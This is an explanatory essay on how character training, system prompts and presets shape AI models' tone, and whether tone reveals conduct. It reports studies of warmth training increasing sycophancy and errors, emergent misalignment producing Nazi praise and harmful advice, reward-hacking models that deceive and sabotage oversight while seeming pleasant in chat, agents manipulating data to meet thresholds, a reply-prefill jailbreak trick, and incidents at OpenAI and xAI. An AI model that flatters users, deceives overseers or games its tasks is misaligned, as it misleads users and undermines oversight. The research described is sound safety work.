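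To measure the change more broadly, the researchers tested which traits the models adopted, because models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour. In a system prompt, they gave the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a user's request from a public collection of chats, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 judgements, the researchers calculated an *Elo score* for each trait, which rises when the trait is picked over another, as a chess player's rating rises after a win.

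Before character training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama was more often colloquial, and Gemma was excitable, enthusiastic and even anxious. The researchers compared how the three models ranked the traits, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three were trained for the loving persona.

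About ten statements and the data generated from them had therefore removed much of the difference left by three companies' own training. This makes it harder to tell where a model came from by its manner, since two assistants may sound alike because one learned from the other's text or because their developers independently wanted the same character.

The training also made the models less likely to adopt traits opposed to the persona, although the statements described only what the researchers wanted. For example, the loving and flourishing personas both reduced arrogance. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the intent of the statements as well as their wording. Some traits had to fall, because every point that one trait gains in an Elo system is a point that another loses. The evidence for the researchers' interpretation is that the traits that fell were the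 natural opposites of the ones that rose.

GLM 4.5 Air wrote the role-played answers that the small models learned from, and later judged which traits those models had adopted. If it associates gentleness with a particular style, the small models could have learned that style and then scored well for matching it. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and say that human raters would strengthen the findings.

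Another experiment tested how easily the model could be made to drop its persona. The researchers added one of eight instructions meant to break the role to each of 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to its "real identity". They then used a separate classifier to predict which of the 11 personas each answer expressed. For comparison, they ran the same test on models given the persona only in a system prompt, and on models under *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal numbers while it writes to push the text towards a trait.

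Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma, but did poorly in Qwen. Character training had the highest average across the three models.

The researchers also tested conversations in which the original model gave the first answer and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". On a scale where 1 means the classifier identified every persona correctly, the fully trained versions of Llama and Gemma scored 0.95 and Qwen scored 0.86. Without the 12,000 self-written transcripts, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen. The transcripts evidently helped the models keep their personas in conversations that had begun without them.

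Trained personas were usually more coherent too. When steered to be sarcastic about vaccines, Llama produced capital letters and a very long hyphenated phrase. GLM 4.5 Air chose the trained models' answers over the steered ones in 78–94% of comparisons, depending on the model. Against models with a system prompt, the trained versions won 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 56.5% for Gemma. With a standard error of 6.2 points, the Gemma result is too close to an even split to count as a difference. Maiya and colleagues suspect that this is because Gemma exaggerates a prompted role less than the other two do. If so, someone reading a single answer from Gemma might be unable to tell a trained persona from a prompted one.

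The paper reports little or no effect on general ability, except in the misaligned persona, whose statements call for misleading advice. The benchmark scores mostly support this, but Qwen is an exception. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Gemma's TruthfulQA scores rose slightly with both personas. Training a kind persona therefore didn't consistently make the models less accurate, though it sometimes changed their other abilities.

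The experiments show that a short description can produce a stable persona. But all three models are small, with fewer than ten billion weights, and commercial developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic may use quite different methods.

### Training, system prompts and presets

A trained persona is part of the model's weights, so it is present in every app and conversation that uses the model. Users can ask for a different tone, but they can't delete the default, which lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A persona in a system prompt lasts only until the operator edits the text. If larger models behave like the ones Maiya and colleagues tested, users can also get a model to drop a prompted persona more easily than a trained one.

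A preset is the only kind of persona users choose themselves. ChatGPT had eight when OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025), three were new, and OpenAI had renamed two others from "Listener" to "Friendly" and from "Robot" to "Efficient". Users can see which preset they have selected, but its name reveals little about the instructions behind it or whether they changed when the name did.

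In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that the model has the same capabilities under every preset and that only the style of its responses differs. iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the finer controls work on top of a user's custom instructions and, according to OpenAI, do not affect reasoning or accuracy.

Even if that is true of accuracy, a preset can involve more than a few lines of instructions. OpenAI had also used a reward signal to train the Nerdy personality, and the goblins appeared in conversations where nobody had selected it. Switching a preset off removes its instructions from the conversation, but not what the model learned when the developer trained it to perform that preset.

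Training is even harder for users to see than a hidden system prompt because it adds no text to the conversation. In rare cases, a user can recover some of the training material. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that wasn't in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training. In January 2026, Anthropic published the full constitution, which is more than ten times as long as Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

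Without Askell's confirmation, Weiss would have had a convincing description of Claude's values that the model might have made up. Even a genuine copy wouldn't have shown him how heavily Anthropic relied on it compared with everything else in the training.

### What an announced change of style reveals

An announcement is often the most direct evidence users get of how a developer wanted a model's style to change. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and promised fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and less "overly declarative phrasing". It said the changes directly reflected user feedback and that such problems don't always show up in benchmarks. Thirteen days later, it updated the model again to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

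Readers can conclude that OpenAI wanted fewer needless caveats and no teasers, but they can't tell much about where the teasers came from. OpenAI didn't name a cause, and the teasers could have come from a reward for replies that keep people talking or from a set of chatty example responses.

Announcements also tend to give the direction of a change but not its size. On May 5, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026), the company described the model's responses as "tighter and more to-the-point", without unnecessary formatting, emojis or follow-up questions. On May 28, OpenAI announced an update to make the same model give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. Someone who read only the first announcement might have thought OpenAI had already dealt with length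 and formatting.

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. During that time, they could check how much had changed by asking the old and new models the same questions.

In October 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT with a feature called Intelligent UI, which changes the layout of answers and so part of their register. It can add diagrams, side-by-side comparisons, calculators and games. ChatGPT can choose the format automatically to suit the question, and it can still use plain text "when that works best". OpenAI didn't explain whether the model learned to choose layouts in training, follows instructions in a system prompt, or relies on separate software.

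The developer also didn't explain in its announcement how it decides what works best, so readers can't tell which kind of response the training rewards. Training on people's preferences between layouts might lead the model to produce more attractive diagrams, whereas measuring whether people solved their problem might often favor a single sentence.

Announcements also leave out how much weight a reward carries. Suppose a developer reduces caveats by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that contains one. On a question about cooking pasta, the answer scores 0.85 with or without a caveat, so even a tiny penalty favours leaving it out. On a question about combining two medicines, the answer scores 0.90 with a warning and 0.75 without. A penalty of 0.10 lowers the first score to 0.80, which still favours the warning, but a penalty of 0.20 lowers it to 0.70, which favours dropping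 the warning. In either case, the developer could truthfully announce that the model now gives fewer unnecessary caveats.

A developer's change to a model's style can also have unintended effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had intended the snapshot to improve the length of responses, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in *content flags*, which mark material for attention. OpenAI didn't explain what the flagged material was or why a change to length had led to more of it. Users who knew only the stated aim would have had no reason to expect the problem.

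The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nothing changed. OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran*, a Malay-language edition of its release notes, lists a shopping wallet and a hub for business owners among the updates for November 10–16, 2026, but no change of style. A user who noticed a new tone that week couldn't rule out an unannounced change. OpenAI, for example, published its note about a mistake with GPT-5.2's thinking time more than three weeks after making it.

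## Whether tone and conduct change together

OpenAI's attempt to adjust the length of o4-mini's answers also led to more flagged content. If such side effects are common, a user who notices a new tone has some reason to expect other changes too.

*Conduct* is what a model does, as opposed to how it sounds. It includes whether the model gets facts right, gives way to a mistaken user, or cheats at a task. Training aimed at either tone or conduct could change the other. Even when neither causes the other, tone could be a useful sign of conduct if the same training changed both.

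### What warmth training did to accuracy

In the most direct test, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to have a warmer tone (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had donated, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o itself and four open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba on the rewritten conversations.

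The original and warm versions answered the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. Allowing for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average on any of the four tests and presumably describes particular models or conditions.)

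The gap in error rate between the warm and original models also depended on what the user wrote around the question. It grew to 11.9 percentage points when the message also expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user offered a wrong answer as their own belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and replied, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

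Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The damage to the warm models therefore came from the warmth or from something else in the warm replies. This result also gives users little reason to expect a curt new version to be less accurate.

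Reply length didn't explain the gap either. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but allowing for this only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. A developer who ran only standard tests would have seen little wrong. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and school maths, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

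The refusal rate may have stayed steady because the training data included many warm refusals, which were one of the six kinds of conversation the researchers sampled equally. Correcting a user's mistake was not one of the six, so the data may have included few examples of doing that warmly.

The weakest point of the experiment is the rewriting, because the researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the facts but checked only 50 messages against the originals. If GPT-4o softened some awkward facts along with the wording, the models would have learned inaccuracy directly from their examples. The researchers also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of training the models, and found smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. But when users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in another, so faulty rewriting is unlikely to explain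 the whole effect.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can also change its whole manner. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning behaviour that emerges from such training and conflicts with what people want from the model.

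*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from that study. Models trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The insecure code was identical with or without such a request, so the model must have learned something from the circumstances in which the assistant supplied it.

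*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

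The researchers then looked inside GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the bad fine-tuning, picked 1,000 whose activity had increased, and turned these up or down to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

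The features that controlled some of the model's worst conduct also respond to particular ways of talking. The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Most of the next strongest features respond to sarcasm, satire or related kinds of writing. Turning up the one for sarcasm and satire could make the model state falsehoods, whereas turning up the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without increasing its factual errors.

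Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation did the same in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

A sinister or sarcastic tone did not reliably indicate how misaligned a model had become. Wang and colleagues trained some models on absurdly wrong advice and others on advice with subtle errors. The models trained on absurd advice gave more satirical answers, but those trained on subtle errors were slightly more misaligned. Part of that difference may come from the grading, which counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned.

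### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a general explanation of such results, which they say draws on others' published ideas. In pre-training, a language model learns to continue text by and about all sorts of people and fictional characters. To do this well, it has to represent what they believe, what they want and how they talk. Post-training then refines one character, which the researchers call the Assistant, and the model writes that character's side of every conversation.

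On this theory, each training example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would have given the reply in the example become more likely, and the others become less likely:

P(character, given the reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply, given the character)

Suppose a model starts with a 45% weight on a warm and honest Assistant, 45% on a dry and honest one, and 10% on a flatterer. A training example shows the Assistant praising a user's poem, a reply that these characters would give 50%, 10% and 90% of the time. Multiplying the weights by these figures and rescaling to total 100% gives new weights of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. The developer wanted warmth, but the example also raised the flatterer's weight from 10% to 25%. After five such examples, the flatterer has about four times the weight of the warm and honest character.

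The developer then adds one example in which the Assistant kindly tells a user that the poem doesn't scan. If the warm and honest character would write this 40% of the time and the flatterer 2%, the flatterer drops to about a fifth as likely. Real training works more slowly than these invented numbers imply, but the calculation shows how two developers could train the same warm tone and get different conduct, depending on whether their examples included any warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of this kind, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but haven't tested whether it preserves both warmth and accuracy.

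The theory also accounts for the insecure code. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, but writing them on request for a class is just helpful. In another case, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Chen and colleagues found patterns for traits such as sycophancy that shift the same way whether training or a system prompt causes the shift. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotion just as well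 as their post-trained versions do. These findings support the claim that post-training reuses what pre-training taught, but they are weaker evidence that changing one of the Assistant's traits changes others, which is the question here.

The theory predicts that a model trained to sound emotionless may come to represent the Assistant as having feelings and hiding them, and so as someone who conceals things. It also predicts that training a model to answer "I don't know" when someone asks for a confidential system prompt should make it more willing to lie elsewhere, whereas training it to answer "I can't say" should not, even though both replies keep the secret and can be polite. Marks and colleagues don't report an experiment on either prediction, but they cite one on a related prediction, in which Tice and colleagues (2026) added more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to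 the pre-training text and got assistants that behaved correspondingly better or worse.

They don't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything a model does, and they expect that much heavier post-training could make the theory less accurate, though they saw no sign of this during 2025. They also point out that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features learned later. If so, researchers would find a disproportionate number of the inherited features and overrate the theory.

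Marks and colleagues say that post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and that the conversation helps determine which one appears. This is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a model is honest in one conversation and deceitful in another, one can always say that the second prompt brought out a different Assistant.

### Good manners in chat and bad conduct elsewhere

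Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% for misalignment on the questions that had exposed the other misaligned models, such as requests for political opinions and complaints of boredom, but it deceived people more and was more likely to sabotage oversight. Someone who only chatted with it would have had no reason to worry, even though the toxic persona feature had become more active inside the model.

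MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar split at Anthropic in models that had learned to exploit their training rewards. After further training on human preferences, the models behaved well in ordinary chat, which that training covered, but still misbehaved much more often in some other tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues reproduced this pattern deliberately by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, which had nothing to do with programming. When they asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as Python code, the figure rose to 25%.

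In another experiment, they trained models on recipes, including fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip.

They also tried to repair a damaged model. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Most of these answers came from two of the eight questions, so the repair had largely worked, but anyone who relied on the standard questions would have thought it had worked completely. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported that 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, but they tested without any such prompt.

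### Whether post-training changes anything but style

If post-training changed only style, users could not infer a change in conduct from a new tone. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found some evidence that post-training mostly changes style. It compared base models with their post-trained versions at each step of a response. At most steps, the two ranked the possible next pieces of text almost identically, and the post-trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top five. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarizes the study as finding that nearly all the differences were in linking words, polite phrases and safety disclaimers.

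Counting words this way understates how much a few of them can change an answer's meaning. Two 200-word answers about combining two medicines could be identical except that one calls the combination "safe" and the other calls it "unsafe". They would share 99.5% of their words, but users who followed them would do opposite things.

The differences were also larger near the start of a response, where a phrase can constrain the rest. Marks and colleagues describe a common trick for getting harmful answers, in which someone writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help", so that helping is the only consistent way to continue. A warm opening might work similarly, since a reply that begins by assuring a sad user that they are right can hardly go on to correct them. This could partly explain why the warm models made more mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues leave the cause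 to future research.

Later work suggests the 2023 conclusion was too broad. Like Lambert, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* treats the ability to reason as an exception. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training can teach new abilities. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new skills.

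Training on style can also weaken safety. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions written in particular styles, and the model became easier to exploit with harmful requests in those styles.

### Rival explanations

Alternatives to the persona selection model give different accounts of what a new tone means. On one view, the persona is a surface over goals that the model learned separately. Marks and colleagues discuss an extreme version in which the language model is like an alien creature, a "shoggoth", wearing the Assistant as a mask. In a milder version, the model has no grand plan but has learned to switch between personas in whatever way earns reward. It might try one manner after another until the user stays longer, even though none of the personas aims to prolong the conversation.

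Another view treats the persona as a set of habits, each tied to the kind of context in which the model learned it. A model could then be courteous in chat and careless in code because it learned those habits in different contexts, much as a person can be a considerate host and a bad driver.

| Explanation | If a developer trains a new tone | If training rewards cheating |
|---|---|---|
| One character produces both tone and conduct | Traits that usually go with the tone change too | The whole character gets worse, in chat as well |
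| A persona covers separate goals | The goals may stay the same | Chat stays pleasant, and conduct gets worse wherever cheating pays |
| Habits belong to contexts | Conduct changes mainly where the examples connect it with the tone | Bad conduct appears where a prompt resembles the training |

Habits alone don't explain emergent misalignment well. None of the coding examples praised Nazis, and training on the same code did much less harm when the users in the examples had asked for it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted whether it would answer that question badly afterward. That suggests the fine-tuning brought out tendencies that were already there, much as the persona selection model would predict.

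Habits better explain the results of Dubiński and colleagues. The fishing trip result is not decisive, because prompts about fish might bring out a poisoner persona. The researchers' experiment with *inoculation prompting* is stronger evidence. This technique adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so the behaviour is no longer evidence of a bad character. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers about personal tastes and history that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of ordinary examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

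Without the technique, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the answer format from training. With the technique and no system prompt at test time, seven of the ten trained models did so at most 1% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates, though results varied a lot between training runs. A model that had learned what the original instruction implies about the Assistant should have become less likely to play Hitler when told the opposite, so the similar wording seems to have been enough to trigger the behavior.

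The same paper weakens the evidence from the class on security. GPT-4.1 models trained on code requested for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question also mentioned a class, although GPT-4o models hardly ever did. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even training on well-behaved examples can cause misbehaviour in other contexts, including matters of privacy and physical safety. General tests missed the problem. General examples of good behaviour did little to fix it, but examples from the affected area helped considerably.

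There is less evidence about hidden goals. If a model had its own aims beneath the persona, they might show when it isn't playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, and the model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant working out a probability with dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the base version usually put the chances near 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the model itself has preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits had carried over to other characters.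 Marks and colleagues think such observations do little to settle the matter.

They also describe how a model could deceive people without sounding deceitful. Suppose a model can play two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would sound sincere because he doesn't know about them, so a user listening for evasiveness wouldn't hear any. Nobody has shown that a commercial model does this.

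Together, the experiments suggest that a model has something between a single character and a set of separate habits. Training can change traits that its examples never mentioned, and the context of a conversation strongly affects whether those traits appear. There is least evidence for hidden goals, but tone is also the least likely place to find it.

### When tone is evidence of conduct

Tone is most informative about conduct when the same training data shaped both. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on a single set of replies, from which they learned both to sympathise and to answer questions, and the models made more mistakes as they became warmer. The models that exploited their rewards learned to cheat in one kind of training and then learned to behave better in chat from another, so their pleasantness was evidence about the second kind of training but almost no evidence about the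 first.

A tone that comes from the product is weaker evidence of a change in conduct, because a system prompt asking for warmth can reduce accuracy, but less reliably than training the model to be warm does.

Users rarely know which training data shaped which behavior, so they need to check a model's conduct in the setting where they depend on it. The warm models did well on standard tests but worse when a user was sad and wrong. The model trained mostly on insecure code seemed fine until someone asked for Python formatting. To learn whether a model will edit a program honestly, a user has to examine the programs it edits, because a friendly conversation about programming is a different task.

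How a model behaves on one task can be a poor guide to how it behaves even on a very similar one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) had models check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then write a report. The models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data to meet the threshold, but in 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant.

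## Why a change in style is hard to trace to its cause

Developers often struggle to explain why a model's tone changed, although they can inspect the training data, the scores and the system prompts. Even the best-documented case, OpenAI's investigation of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, produced only a tentative explanation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. It rolled out one of these updates on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later admitted that the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

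The update combined several intended improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with a reply. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

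OpenAI tested the combined model before launch on its standard question sets, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophantic behaviour.

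OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, and some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off. The company says they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The New York Times gives a different account, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In The Decoder's summary of the Times report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version was too sycophantic, and managers approved it because people in the A/B test came back more often. If the Times is right, the testers had identified the problem just by talking to the model, and their warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

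By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. A daily ChatGPT user could have received responses that week from the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and then the old model again. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it had expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

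Restoring the old model undid all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. It didn't remove all the sycophancy either. The Decoder reports that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who had had incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The April update may therefore have made an existing tendency strong enough to be widely noticed.

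OpenAI's explanation changed within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it described several changes that "may have played a part" in combination, and called this an early assessment. The account reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Willison (2025), who had found the first statement thin and suspected ChatGPT's memory feature, noted that the new account implicated memory but didn't establish it as the cause.

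### How small changes combine

A developer can test every change separately and still miss what the changes do together, as the formula for the ideal trained model shows. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies are flattering and that β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.05. The developer is considering two changes to the rewards, and each would give flattering replies an extra 0.09 points. All the figures are invented.

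| Version | Extra reward for flattery | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0 | 1% |
| New reward for user feedback | 0.09 | 6% |
| Less weight on accuracy | 0.09 | 6% |
| Both changes | 0.18 | 27% |

Adding the two separate increases would predict a share of about 11%. The real share is much higher because each change multiplies the odds of flattery by about six, so both together multiply them by about 37. A third change of the same size would raise the share to 69%.

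A tester who read 20 replies from a version with one change would find about one flattering reply and could easily dismiss it. The tester would find five or six in 20 replies from the combined version.

The combination also makes it hard to work out afterwards how much each change contributed. Removing either change from the combined version reduces flattery from 27% to 6%, so each seems responsible for 21 points of a 26-point increase. Those shares add up to 42 points, and there is no single correct way to divide the actual increase between the two changes. To measure such effects properly, the developer would have to train versions with different combinations of changes, and ten changes allow 1,024 combinations.

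OpenAI tested the finished model, but not for sycophancy. A single test for it would have been enough to reveal the problem, though not its cause. If OpenAI's account is right, the separate tests looked good because the problem came from the combination of changes, and the company launched the model because no test had revealed the problem.

### Edited instructions

A model's style can also change without any new training. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the Grok team blamed a software update on the night of July 7 that had affected the bot through outdated code.

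The team looked for the instructions responsible by running *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what difference it makes. According to the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, they identified three: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The last two were mostly about style. The team said these instructions led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread even when those posts contained hate speech. On this account, an instruction about tone changed Grok's behavior without any change to its weights.

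The statement gives no figures for the effect of each line. Another possible cause is that xAI had edited Grok's published system prompt within the same few days. Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* links the Hitler remarks to this prompt rather than to the outdated code. The two sets of instructions overlapped in content and timing, so people who saw only Grok's posts could hardly have told which was responsible.

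The New York Times provided better evidence of what a system prompt can do. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through xAI's *API*, which lets outside software use a model directly, and supplied system prompts that xAI had used at different times. When they asked which political side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May 16 prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt.

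By July 11, according to FlowingData (2025), Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The leftward movement was presumably unintended, since Musk had been complaining that Grok was too "woke". These results concern political content rather than tone, but they show that guessing an instruction from its effects is risky. Someone who had asked only about abortion and discrimination might have concluded that xAI wanted a more left-wing chatbot.

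A hidden instruction can even make a wordy model seem curt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. The model tended to be wordier than its predecessor, so on the same day Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* quotes the instruction, which told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Anyone who found the replies in Claude Code curt and blamed the new model would have mistaken the effect of the instruction for a trait of the model.

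Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding any harm. Later ablations with a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. It says the instruction hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt, so interacting changes can be a problem in system prompts as well as in training. Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how much shorter the replies had become.

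### Faults and changed defaults

The instruction about length was the last of three causes that Anthropic identified after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. The first was a change on March 4, when the company reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

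The remaining cause was a bug. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, it would delete Claude's older reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked a record of why it had made earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. A user could easily have mistaken this for a new personality, since a scatterbrained character would produce similar replies.

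The three changes affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that people reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Programmers who used the same Claude models through the API were unaffected. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

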